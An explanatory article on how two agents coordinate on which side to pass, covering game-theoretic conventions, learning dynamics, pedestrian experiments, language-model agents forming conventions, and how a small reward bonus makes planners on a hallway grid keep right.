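# Passing on the right: how a small reward produces a shared convention between agents

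## The passing problem and the terms needed to state it

In the passing problem, two agents (people, cars, robots or programs) come towards each other, and each must choose a side. It is one of the smallest coordination games, in which players do best by matching their choices and more than one match works. Passing on the right means that each agent keeps to its own right, so the oncoming agent goes by on its left. Passing on the left works just as well, so wanting to get past gives an agent no reason to prefer one side. Philosophers use the problem to explain what a convention is. People who program robots also face it in practice, and can settle it by adding a small reward for keeping to one named side.

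Most people know the problem from corridors. Two people meet face to face. She steps to her right and he steps to his left, which puts them both along the same wall, still blocking each other. Both notice and step across, so they block each other again along the opposite wall. If only one of them had moved, they would have passed. Both want to pass and are trying to be helpful, but neither knows what the other is about to do.

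### The encounter as a two-by-two game

Two agents, A and B, each receive a payoff of 1 if they pass and 0 if they block each other. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Game Theory Week 1*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same numbers for two drivers heading towards each other in a country without traffic rules.

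A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. "Both keep right" is an equilibrium because if either agent alone switches to the left, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. "Both keep left" is an equilibrium for the same reason. Game theorists call these equilibria pure, because neither agent chooses at random, and strict, because an agent that deviates alone lowers its own payoff.

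There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent picks a side by tossing a fair coin. If B does this, A's expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ whether it keeps right or left, so A cannot do better than tossing a coin too. The same is true for B. Two of the four equally likely combinations are mismatches, so half of all encounters fail and each agent averages ½, compared with 1 in either pure equilibrium.

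The mixed equilibrium is also fragile. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep right. Keeping right is worth *p* to A and keeping left is worth 1 − *p*, so A should keep right as soon as *p* exceeds ½. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), derives this threshold for the same payoffs and shows how it moves when the payoffs change. In one of his examples, each agent gets 3 if both choose the first option and 1 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the agent that chose the first option loses 26 and the other gets 0. An agent should then choose the first option only if it is more than 90% confident that its partner will do the same, even though matching on the first option is better for both.

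Whether two agents who pass on the right are doing "the same thing" depends on how their actions are described. Their actions match when described by each agent's own right and left, but differ when described by the walls, since one agent walks along the north wall and the other along the south. *Convention for One* (2026) distinguishes correlative coordination games, in which the players must match, from complementary ones, in which they must differ. Lewis had argued that this difference is spurious because some description of the actions will always turn one kind into the other. He is right about the game, but anyone who wants to reward an agent for keeping to a side still has to choose a description, and rewarding both agents for keeping to the north wall would put them in each other's way.

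### Convention and norm

A convention is a regular choice among several workable ones that each agent follows because it expects the others to. This form of the idea comes from Lewis, and *Convention for One* describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. In his first version, a regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention of a population if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. His later, stricter version, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), also requires an alternative regularity that people would have preferred to follow had the others followed it. This condition expresses the idea that conventions are arbitrary. All of these conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that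 everyone knows, and so on. Critics have disputed nearly every condition, including common knowledge, but the core of the account has held up well.

Keeping right in corridors easily fits the core. A person who expects others to keep right does best by keeping right too, which gives them another reason to expect it next time. People could also manage without the convention by walking anywhere and adjusting as they go, as *Convention for One* points out about pavements. The convention saves them the effort of working out how to pass each time they meet.

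Lewis holds that a regularity can be a convention no matter how it began. Two people may agree on a side, or choose one by luck and repeat it. He imagines four campers who agree that each will look for firewood in a different direction. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never promised anything still goes in his predecessor's direction, because nobody else will be searching there. By the same reasoning, a regularity that an engineer installs can also become a convention, provided that the agents come to follow it because they expect each other to.

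Lewis also considers what happens when someone rewards or punishes people for choosing one side. American police stop drivers who keep left, so each driver has a reason to keep right that does not depend on what other drivers do. Lewis thinks this changes little. If he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, despite the police, because a collision is worse than a fine. The fine lowers the payoff for driving on the left, but everyone driving on the left is still an equilibrium, as is everyone driving on the right.

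A norm is a pattern of behaviour that agents follow and expect others to follow, whether or not anyone punishes a breach. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, define it in nearly the same words, without mentioning punishment. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, report the common, narrower view that norms are conventions backed by social regulation or the threat of sanction, while a convention may persist through coordination alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* treats this distinction as crucial to identifying which kind of pattern one is looking at.

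Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms. Someone who breaks a convention acts against the preferences of others and against his own, so others will tend to reproach or distrust him. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, accepts this tendency but argues that Lewis still misses something essential to conventions, because rational agents could keep up a Lewisian convention without ever thinking that anyone *ought* to follow it. She also argues that a convention can exist without general conformity. A social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes although hardly anyone still sends them, but Lewis has to deny that this is a convention.

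Shymanski and colleagues note the distinction between "convention" and "norm" but treat the words as interchangeable, because their simulated agents copy their neighbours and do not punish each other. The same is reasonable for two agents in a hallway, since the model has no police or reproaches. A settled habit of keeping right is then both a convention by Lewis's core test and a norm in the sense of Ho and colleagues.

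### What planning needs

The two-by-two game reduces an encounter to a single choice. A robot in a corridor chooses at every step and has to work out when to step aside and when to return, so describing its problem takes a few more terms.

A **state** is a full description of the situation at one moment; in a hallway, this means the positions of both agents. An **action** is something an agent can do in a state, such as moving forward or waiting. A **reward** is a number the agent receives when one state changes to the next. A **policy** assigns an action to every situation an agent can be in. Unlike a route, it also covers situations off the intended path, such as when the partner has just stepped the wrong way.

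Rewards arrive at different times, and a **discount factor**, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. The lecture slides in UBC's *Game Theory* (2006), from the University of British Columbia, give the value of a sequence of rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on as

V = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Ho and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.95. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, then arriving on the sixth step is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, and arriving on the seventh is worth about 0.735. Each extra step reduces the value by 5%, so the planner prefers short routes even though no rule penalises delay.

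With one agent, these ingredients and a rule that gives the probability of each next state make up a Markov decision process. Such a problem has an optimal policy, which takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward in every state. With several agents, it becomes a **stochastic game**, played over many steps, in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on all the agents' simultaneous actions. Ho and colleagues point out that "optimal policy" has no direct counterpart in such a game, because each agent has its own reward function. One can instead look for equilibria between policies, or specify how the agents learn and see which policies they end up with.

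### The hallway grid

Ho and colleagues built a small hallway to compare pairs of human players with two models of planning, and it serves well as a running example. The hallway is a grid with 5 columns and 3 rows. Agent A starts at the left end of the middle row and agent B at the right end, each on the other's goal. At every step, both agents act simultaneously, either moving one cell up, down, left or right, or waiting. If they try to enter the same cell or swap cells, they collide and stay where they were. The round ends as soon as one agent reaches its own goal and succeeds only if both arrive on the same step, so an agent gains nothing by arriving first.

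The problem is small enough to plan exactly, because two agents can stand on the 15 cells in only 210 ways and, with five actions each, have only 25 joint actions.

Each agent is four steps from its goal in a straight line, but they cannot both walk straight. After one step, A is in the second column and B is in the fourth, and they collide if both then try to enter the third. If B waits while A enters the third column, they end up in neighbouring cells and can only move forward by swapping places, which is forbidden. At least one agent therefore has to leave the middle row and return to it, which adds two moves to the four, so the shortest joint solution takes 6 steps. The other agent can use its two spare steps to wait or to make its own detour through the remaining outer row.

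The agents face opposite ways, so each has a different row on its right. A starts at the left end of the grid and travels towards the right end, so the bottom row is on its right. B travels the other way, so the top row is on its right. To pass on the right, A moves down, four cells along the bottom row, and then up, while B moves up, four cells along the top row, and then down. After three steps they are level in the middle column, each with the other on its left, and after six they reach their goals at the same time.

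An encounter can be summarized by the row each agent uses to pass the other. Each agent has three possible rows, so there are nine combinations. Ho and colleagues count a combination as a success if the pair can finish in the minimum of 6 steps, which requires the two agents to use different rows. Six of the nine combinations are successes.

| | B in top row (B's right) | B in middle row | B in bottom row (B's left) |
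|---|---|---|---|
| **A in top row (A's left)** | fail | success, other on the right | success, other on the right |
| **A in middle row** | success, other on the left | fail | success, other on the right |
| **A in bottom row (A's right)** | success, other on the left | success, other on the left | fail |

In three of the six successes, each agent has the other on its left as they pass, and in the other three, on its right. Both agents keep to their own right in only one success, where A is in the bottom row and B is in the top row. In the other two successes where each has the other on its left, one agent steps to its right and the other stays in the middle row.

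In the two-by-two game, an agent that switches sides alone loses its whole payoff. The grid has a middle row, so if B passes along the top, A succeeds equally well in the middle row or the bottom row. All six successful combinations are equilibria, but none is strict. Lewis's definition of a coordination problem requires at least two strict equilibria, so this choice of rows would not qualify, though he grants that his requirement is the strongest of several defensible ones. The reward for arriving gives A a reason to avoid B's row, but no reason to return to the row it used last time.

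## Finding out what the agents do without a bonus

Before writing a bonus, a designer should run the agents without one. It is useful to record how many encounters fail, how often an agent changes its row or side between encounters, and which side the agents settle on, if they settle. The designer has to repeat the run from fresh starts, since agents that settled on the right once may settle on the left next time.

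### Two best responders on the grid

A best responder predicts what its partner will do and chooses the best reply. The simplest kind predicts that the partner will repeat its last choice. In the two-by-two game, two such agents that have just passed on the right will do so forever, because keeping right is the only best reply to a partner who keeps right. If they have just blocked each other, both switch sides at once and block each other again, as two people meeting in a corridor sometimes do.

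Because the hallway grid has three rows, the agents may not repeat even a successful pass. Suppose A has just passed along the middle row and B along the top. A expects B to take the top row again, so the middle and bottom rows are equally good for A. B expects A to take the middle row again, so the top and bottom rows are equally good for B. If each breaks the tie with a fair coin, the four possible outcomes are equally likely.

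| A's next row | B's next row | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle | top | success, same pattern | 0.25 |
| bottom | top | success, new pattern | 0.25 |
| middle | bottom | success, new pattern | 0.25 |
| bottom | bottom | collision | 0.25 |

Ho and colleagues use this case to show why best responders keep changing rows. In one of the new patterns, A is at the bottom and B is at the top, so both agents are keeping to their own right. They don't stay there either, because each again has two equally good replies, which leads to the same four-way split.

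They compare this with the mixed equilibrium of the grid, in which each agent ignores the past and picks each row with probability 1/3. The agents then choose the same row in one round out of three, and each changes its row two times out of three. That looks worse than a collision rate of 0.25, but 0.25 is only the rate straight after a success. After a collision in the top row, say, each agent expects the other to stay there and chooses between the remaining two rows, so they collide again with probability ½. If *f* is the long-run share of rounds that fail, then

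*f* = ¼(1 − *f*) + ½*f*,

which gives *f* = 1/3. Each agent changes its row half the time after a success and always after a failure, which comes to two times out of three. In the long run, then, best responders that remember one round do exactly as badly as agents choosing at random.

Ho and colleagues also simulated best responders, but gave them a longer memory in which older rounds counted for less. Their figures therefore differ somewhat from these, but their agents also kept changing rows. Pairs of people on the same grid changed rows far less often, so the task does not force the switching.

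### How one side can win through learning

Agents can also settle on a side without predicting anyone, by learning from their own payoffs. In a simple version of the process, each agent in a population keeps two numbers, its estimates of what keeping right and keeping left are worth. The following steps then repeat:

1. Two agents meet at random.
2. Each takes the side with the higher estimate, or occasionally tries the other one.
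3. Each receives 1 if they pass and 0 if they block each other.
4. Each moves its estimate for the side it took a fraction of the way towards the payoff it received.

The last step is the core of Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. With a fraction of 0.1 and both estimates starting at 0.5, an agent that passes on the right raises its estimate for right to 0.55 and will prefer right next time. Once more than half of the population keeps right, agents that try both sides find that keeping right earns more reward, and more of them switch to the right, so a lead that arose by chance tends to grow.

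Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, gave the name social learning to a process in which agents repeatedly play a game with different members of their society, and each learns its policy from all these encounters together. Several combinations of actions in the game give equally good rewards. The name distinguishes this process from learning against one fixed opponent. Agents that keep changing partners need a passing habit that works with everyone, not one that suits only a single pair. Sen and Airiau ask whether the whole population converges on one norm, and they vary its size, the mix of learning methods and the number of social groups. *Emergence of conventions through social learning* (Airiau, 2015) presents a later version in which agents meet only their neighbours in a fixed network and take no account of which neighbour they meet.

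Learning from payoffs can produce a convention even when the convention leaves some agents slightly worse off. Sugawara (2011), in *Emergence of Norms for Social Efficiency in Partially Iterative Non-Coordinated Games*, put 20 agents on each lane of a two-lane ring road 100 units long. At four random places the lanes merge into one, and two agents that meet there must each proceed or stay. If both proceed, they deadlock and have to back out. If both stay, they face the same choice again. Sugawara defined five sets of payoffs, ran societies in which every agent had the same set, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. He measured efficiency by the average time an agent took to get round the road.

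| Type of agent | Both proceed | It proceeds, other stays | It stays, other proceeds | Both stay | Did round trips get faster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Moderate | −5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Selfish | −5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | yes |
| Generous | −5 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | yes |
| Self-centred | −5 | 3 | −5 | −0.5 | no |

Selfish agents learned to resolve the conflict even though they lost 0.5 by giving way, because they lost ten times as much in a deadlock. A self-centred agent loses 5 whenever the other agent proceeds, regardless of its own action, so in a single encounter it never gains by staying. If agents do not settle, the designer should therefore first check how much the existing reward penalises the agent that steps aside.

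Agents can also learn to avoid most collisions without settling on a side. In *The Sidewalk Problem*, Isele and Fujimura (2018) trained an agent to pass an oncoming one. The reward was 0.5 for each agent that reached its goal, with a penalty of 0.5 for a collision and small penalties for each step and for straying from the centre line. One of the learner's partners was a planner that recomputed the shortest route at every step, with a penalty for space near the learner. The learner tended to walk straight at its goal and make the planner go round. In another set-up, one learning algorithm controlled both agents, but only one agent received extra reward for getting closer to its goal. The other learned to move out of the way and never reached its own goal. A designer who recorded only collisions would count either case as a success, but two learners trained with the planner would meet head-on,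 because each would have learned that the other gives way. The designer should therefore also record which side the agents pass on.

Stepping aside case by case becomes harder with more traffic. *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) describes simulated drivers that learned road rules that nobody had coded in, and identifies noisy perception and a high density of agents as the most important conditions.

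### Rare mistakes and the long run

In these models, chance early encounters decide which side wins. The economist Peyton Young asked what happens over a much longer time if agents keep making occasional mistakes. In his model, from *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), different players play the same game repeatedly. Each looks at an incomplete sample of what earlier players did and chooses the best reply to it. The players need no common knowledge and very little rationality.

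*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) summarises what happens when nobody makes mistakes. If the sample is small enough compared with the history players can draw on, play in a broad class of games settles into one equilibrium that has lasted "for as long as anybody can remember". If that equilibrium is keeping right, every later sample contains only people keeping right, so everyone continues to do so. Different early rounds could have led everyone to keep left.

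When players make mistakes, no convention is permanent, because enough errors close together can always switch the population to the other side. Suppose each player samples 20 past choices and takes the wrong side by mistake once in 100 times. In a population that keeps right, a player has no reason to move left until at least 10 of the 20 sampled choices are mistakes. If mistakes are independent, the probability of 10 in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, so the population will almost never switch this way.

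When the payoffs differ, one convention is usually easier to leave than the other. In Lewis's example from the previous section, an agent should choose the first option only if it is more than 90% confident of its partner. In a sample of 20, two mistakes can make a player doubt the first option, but it takes 18 to make it doubt the second. As mistakes become very rare, the population spends almost all of its time at the second option, even though the first pays everyone more. Young calls such an equilibrium stochastically stable and proves a general theorem for computing it. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) found in a similar model that ongoing mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive.

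When the two sides are equally good, the theory predicts that the population will nearly always be on one side or the other, but not which one. This is because leaving either side takes 10 mistakes, and every path from one side to the other has a mirror image with the same probability.

The same arithmetic explains why a small bonus might be enough. If each player gets an extra 0.1 for keeping right, whether or not the encounter succeeds, keeping right is worth *p* + 0.1 and keeping left is worth 1 − *p*, so players are indifferent at *p* = 0.45 instead of 0.5. Switching from right to left then takes 11 mistakes in a sample of 20, while switching from left to right takes 9. At one mistake in 100, the two extra mistakes make the switch from right to left roughly 10,000 times rarer than the reverse.

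A designer should not rely too heavily on this, because the waiting times are enormous. A population that starts on the left still needs 9 mistakes close together before it moves, and the probability of that is 1 in 10¹⁸. The model also assumes that agents err independently, but the operator of a robot fleet can change every robot's side in one software update. *Coalitional stochastic stability* objects that the theory can give unrealistic results in games where players can act together.

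Agents that deliberately keep to the other side can overturn a convention faster than mistakes can. Shymanski and colleagues simulated agents that copy their neighbours, and added a committed minority that never changes its choice and can move through the network. Earlier studies estimated that overturning a convention takes a minority of around 20–30% of the population. In many of the configurations that Shymanski and colleagues tried, the minority always won if the simulation ran long enough, and it won sooner the more it moved.

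### Which side pedestrians take

In many places, most pedestrians keep to one side without being paid to. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, measured this in a hospital corridor in Bordeaux, 7.88 metres long and 1.75 metres wide. Forty people aged 18 to 30 walked back and forth alone, then past a person standing still, then past another walker coming the other way. They slightly preferred stepping to the right of someone standing still, and the preference was much clearer when both people were moving. A computer model with the same tiny rightward bias in both conditions reproduced the difference. Moussaïd and colleagues conclude that mutual adjustment amplifies a weak individual bias. This might happen because, if one walker drifts to the right a little early, the easiest way past for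 the other is also to the right.

They found the same amplification in a shopping street, where they tracked 2,670 pedestrians over half an hour. People walking in opposite directions formed two lanes and strongly preferred one side. When the street was less crowded, both flows spread almost evenly across it, so each walker's bias was not enough to separate them without frequent encounters.

More recent experiments confirm that the preference can be strong. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* (2016) repeated a French corridor experiment in which 81% of people had stepped to the right. In its virtual version, pairs of Swiss participants passed on the right in over 95% of trials. Because the two experiments drew on different populations, the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the virtual setting.

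Crowding sometimes weakens the preference for one side. In circle antipode experiments, people stand around a circle and all walk to the opposite point at once. *Go left or right?* (2019) reports that 64 pedestrians preferred the right, but that the preference weakened as one of the circles became more crowded, apparently because people got stuck on their preferred side and tried the other. Keeping right works on a street because most encounters there are head-on, but it helps less in the middle of a circle, where people arrive from every direction. Individual walkers in the same study were not consistent across repetitions, so the average did not come from a mixture of people who always go right and people who always go left.

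The origin of the preference is less certain. Moussaïd and colleagues interpret it as a convention that persists because individuals do best by choosing the same side as the majority. They cite right-hand walking in parts of Great Britain, where cars drive on the left, as evidence against car traffic as the explanation. The theory predicts that different regions will settle on different sides. Consistent with this, *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density* (2012) found that pedestrian flows in Japan kept to the left of the corridor in every environment it examined.

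However, Thomas, Churches and colleagues (2017), in *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking*, found a bias in people who had nobody to coordinate with. They asked 36 Australians and 34 Swiss to walk through the middle of a doorway. The Swiss, who drive on the right, veered significantly to the right, and the Australians did not. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people have a general attentional bias towards the right, which driving on the right increases slightly and driving on the left reduces. This is compatible with the learning account, since a small bias could give one side the early lead that learning then amplifies. The two sides would then not be quite equal for people, whereas they are equal on the grid.

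People who favor one side when passing each other may not do the same with a robot. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* (2025) recorded people stepping out of the way of an autonomous mobile robot and found that they went right 43% of the time, which was not a significant preference for either side. An engineer who has watched people pass each other in a building still has to check how they pass the robot.

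### Conventions among language-model agents

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also settle on conventions by playing repeatedly with one another. Ashery and colleagues (2025) showed this for populations in which any agent could meet any other, and also found that a committed minority could overturn the convention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) asked what changes when agents meet only their neighbours and remember only their last few encounters.

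Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used 16 agents, all instances of the model Gemini 2.0 Flash, and connected each to three others. In every round the program picked one connected pair, and both agents chose one of ten letters at the same time. Matching letters earned each agent 100 points, and different letters lost each 50. The agents saw their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters and had instructions to maximise their own score. The researchers tested eight networks and ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each. They had first checked that the model had no favourite letter. In 2,000 prompts without any history, it chose the ten letters about equally often.

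Within about 200 rounds, the median run was down to three or fewer letters, though only a minority of runs had reached a single letter. The agents' choices fitted a rule called fictitious play better than a rule based on which letters had earned the agent itself rewards. Under fictitious play, an agent works out how often its partners recently chose each letter and picks the best reply, so it is a best responder with a longer memory. These best responders settled where those on the hallway grid did not, perhaps because the only good reply to a letter is the same letter, whereas a row on the grid has two good replies.

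The effect of memory depended on the network. Four of the networks, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralised, have short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which they call centralised, have longer paths and more clustering.

| Network | Encounters remembered | Share of matches in the last 50 rounds | Rounds until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 0.996 | 419 |
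| Decentralised | 10 | 0.852 | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 0.942 | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 0.891 | 190 |

"Settled" means that the number of letters in use had stopped changing much, though several letters could still be in use. Centralised networks of agents with long memories settled fastest because the agents in each neighbourhood quickly agreed on their own letter. Agents that linked neighbourhoods matched less often than other agents because their partners on either side tended to use different letters. Each round involves two of the 16 agents, so settling took from about 24 to about 116 encounters per agent.

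The evidence comes from one fairly old Gemini model, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also showed 240 of the same histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. The choice rule therefore looks fairly general among models of that class, though neither of the other two played a full game. Passing offers two options instead of ten, which should make agreement easier, but two neighbourhoods could still settle on opposite sides.

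### Which side, how soon, and whether groups agree

A designer who relies on a convention to emerge cannot choose the side. If the two sides are equally good and the agents start without a bias, they should settle on each side in about half of training runs. The designer can only find out which side they settled on by checking after training.

The time agents take to form a convention is also hard to predict. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert changed it almost fivefold by varying only the memory and the network, and Sugawara's self-centred agents did not become more efficient. Agents collide while they are learning, which is expensive in a warehouse, though not in a simulation.

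The greatest difficulty arises when agents learn in separate groups. Two groups that settle independently will agree on a side with probability 1/2, four groups with probability 1/8, and ten with probability 1/512. Suppose two groups of equal size have settled on opposite sides and now share a building. About half of an agent's encounters are with the other group, and these all fail until some agents relearn, so agents succeed only about half the time, no better than if they chose sides at random. Each group would still have scored perfectly when tested alone. Moussaïd and colleagues raise the same concern about people, and warn that planners of international sports events should allow for crowds with different side preferences.

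If a fleet trains together and shares its corridors with nobody else, either side will do, and the designer can leave the reward alone as long as the agents reliably settle on one. A robot that will work among people or another maker's robots has to pass on the side they already use. Its designer has to specify that side before training starts and needs a way to write it into the reward.

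## Writing the bonus and planning with it

A designer can write "keep right" as a reward for being in situations that fit a description. Ho and colleagues represent norms this way. A feature is a yes-or-no description of a situation, such as "A is in the bottom row", and it counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. Each feature *f* has a weight θ, which is the reward it brings. The total reward of agent *i* in state *s* is

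*R*ᵢ(*s*) = *R*ᵢ,task(*s*) + *R*norm(*s*), where *R*norm(*s*) = θ₁*f*₁(*s*) + θ₂*f*₂(*s*) + …

The task term is the agent's own reward, in this case for reaching its goal. The norm term is the same for all agents, and each knows that the others plan with it too. Each agent therefore has a reason to keep right and to expect its partner to do the same. Ho and colleagues had their simulated agents infer the weights from earlier rounds, but a designer who already knows which side to use can set them directly.

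This way of representing a norm also fits how people behave on the grid. The human pairs in the hallway experiment changed rows in only 14% of rounds, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of simulated pairs that planned with an inferred norm term. They collided more often than those simulated pairs, but less often than best responders. Ho and colleagues consider this consistent with people learning the same kind of norm imperfectly.

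The norm term should guide the agents without counting towards their score. *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, by Liu, Singh and colleagues, separates these two uses of reward. A team has one given reward that measures how well it does, while each agent plans with its own guidance reward, which can differ from the given one. In two small grid worlds, teams that learned their guidance rewards did better on the given reward than teams that planned with it directly, even after accounting for the extra computation. For passing, the given reward is the one for arriving, and a designer should judge the agents by that alone.

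### The full plan on the hallway grid

Suppose each agent receives 10 when both reach their goals on the same step, with a discount factor of 0.95 as before. Each agent also receives a passing bonus of 1 if it is in its own right-hand row when they pass, which is the bottom row for A and the top row for B. They pass on the first step that leaves them level with each other or with their sides swapped. The program gives the bonus at most once per round, so the state must record whether they have passed yet. This doubles the 210 possible arrangements of the agents to 420 states.

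A joint planner chooses all the agents' actions together to maximise their summed reward. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier calls the general model for such problems a multiagent Markov decision process. Because the planner controls every agent, it can treat each of the 25 joint actions as a single action and solve the problem as it would for one agent.

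The planner works backwards from the end. If both agents are one step from their goals, the best joint action earns 20, so that state is worth 20. A state two steps from the end is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, and a state three steps from the end is worth 0.95 × 19 = 18.05. The agents pass on the third of the six steps, so the planner adds any bonuses to the value of the state just before that step. Repeating the calculation back to the start gives the following summed values.

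| Steps left | Situation | Both in right-hand rows | One in right-hand row | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about to arrive | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 2 | | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19.00 |
| 3 | just passed | 18.05 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| 4 | about to pass | 19.15 | 18.15 | 17.15 |
| 5 | | 18.19 | 17.24 | 16.29 |
| 6 | start | 17.28 | 16.38 | 15.48 |

Without the bonus, all six successful row combinations are worth 15.48. With it, three stay at 15.48, and two rise to 16.38 because one agent is in its right-hand row and the other is in the middle. The remaining combination, with A in the bottom row and B in the top row, rises to 17.28. A longer plan cannot beat this, because the agents cannot arrive before the sixth step or pass before the third, and no plan earns more than two bonuses.

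The designer specified only where the agents should be as they pass. The planner computed from the reward for arriving that each agent should move aside by the third step, return to the middle row and reach its goal at the same time as its partner.

The policy also specifies what to do after a mistake. Suppose B steps down at the start instead of up, so that both agents are in the bottom row, and each then moves one cell forward. The best joint plan from there is for B to step up into the middle row while A walks straight on. They pass with A on its own right and still arrive on the sixth step. If B went up to the top row instead, they would earn a second bonus but arrive two steps later, and the plan would have a lower value from that point (17.38 against 18.10).

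### What the bonus does to best responders

A best responder chooses only its own row, so the summed value does not determine its choice. If A expects B in the top or middle row, its only best reply is now the bottom row. If A expects B in the bottom row, the middle and top rows are equally good best replies. The same holds for B with top and bottom exchanged.

Only two of the six successful combinations are still equilibria. If both agents are in their right-hand rows, the equilibrium is strict, because either agent would lose its bonus by moving. If both are in their left-hand rows, the equilibrium is weak. Neither agent can gain by moving alone, because its partner occupies the row that would earn it the bonus, but either can move to the middle without losing any reward. That move empties the partner's right-hand row, so the partner can then move there.

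Best responders that remember one round and break ties with a fair coin therefore drift away from the left. If they have just passed in their left-hand rows, they reach the right-hand pattern after 3.7 rounds on average and then stay there. Without the bonus, they would keep failing in one round out of three. The middle row makes it possible for them to leave the left. In the two-by-two game, which has no middle row, "both keep left" is still a strict equilibrium under a small bonus, so best responders that start there stay there.

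### Ties in timing

The bonus determines which row each agent uses, but not the order of its moves. To use the bottom row, A has to make four moves to the right, one down and one up. It can move down on the first, second or third step and still draw level with B on the third, then return to the middle row on the fourth, fifth or sixth. All of these timings are equally good for A, and the mirror-image timings are equally good for B.

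If one program controls both agents, it picks a joint plan without collisions. If each agent runs its own planner, they can pick timings that clash, in either of two places:

1. Both have walked one cell forward in the middle row, so that one empty cell separates them. If both then walk forward again, they collide.
2. They have just passed and are level in the third column. If both return to the middle row at once, they try to enter the same cell.

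Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin whenever two of its moves are equally good. The agents reach the first situation in a quarter of rounds and collide there with probability ¼, or 1/16 overall. They always reach the second, and collide there with probability ¼. The chance of at least one collision is 1 − (15/16 × 3/4), or about 30%, so the bonus does not reliably prevent collisions. Each collision delays the agents by only one step, since they stay where they were and try again.

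Always breaking ties the same way can be worse than breaking them at random. Two agents that always prefer moving forward to moving sideways block each other forever in the first situation, and two that always prefer moving sideways do so in the second. Stepping aside as early as possible and returning as late as possible works. The designer can make the best plan unique by writing this as a tie-breaking rule or by adding a tiny reward, say 0.01, for each step an agent spends in its right-hand row.

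### Starting off-centre

The same bonus can produce different behaviour from a different starting position. Suppose A starts one cell higher, in the top row, which is on its left, while B still starts in the middle row and the goals stay the same. A can now walk along the top row and step down to its goal in five moves, while B walks along the middle row and waits once. If A goes to its right-hand row instead, it has to cross two rows, and the round takes seven steps.

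| A's row | B's row | Steps | Bonuses | Value with a bonus of 1 | Value with a bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | middle | 5 | 0 | 16.29 | 16.29 |
| middle | top | 6 | 1 | 16.38 | 15.93 |
| bottom | top | 7 | 2 | 16.42 | 15.56 |

With a bonus of 1, the planner still has both agents keep right, but by a small margin. With a bonus of 0.5, it lets them pass on the left, because the penalty for two extra steps is larger than the two bonuses combined. From the symmetrical central start, both bonuses produce the same plan because keeping right takes no extra time, so a designer who tests only that start will not notice the difference. The designer can decide whether agents should cross a corridor to keep right by setting the size of the bonus.

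### Features relative to the walls or to the other agent

Ho and colleagues distinguish landmark-based features, which locate an agent relative to something fixed, from agent-relative features, which locate it relative to another agent. "A is below its goal's row" is landmark-based. "The oncoming agent is on my left" is agent-relative and sounds closer to what passing on the right means.

On the grid, the agent-relative feature is less precise because it is true of three of the six successful combinations, and a planner that earns a bonus for it values all three equally. When best responders have just passed in their right-hand rows, each expects the same reward for staying as for moving to the middle, so a quarter of the time both move to the middle and block each other. In the long run they fail in one round out of nine, compared with one in three without a bonus and none with a bonus for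 the right-hand row.

Agent-relative features work in an open square, where no wall marks the right-hand side. They are false when nobody is coming, so an agent walking alone has no reason to detour. They also give both agents the same reward, because when two agents face each other, either each has the other on its left or neither does.

This helps with training. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a class of games in which agents converge to a Nash equilibrium reasonably fast when each improves its own policy by gradient steps. A game belongs to this class if all agents receive the same reward, or if each receives a shared reward plus a term that depends only on its own action. Neither condition determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

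People seem to favour landmarks, at least on a screen. In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues had pairs play ten rounds in one walled courtyard and then ten in another. In the first, players could head straight for their goals through the entrances. In the second, they had to move up to reach the entrances before crossing. Players who had learned a habit only as a sequence of moves would have had to work out a new one for the second courtyard, but the 42 pairs with usable data carried their habits over systematically.

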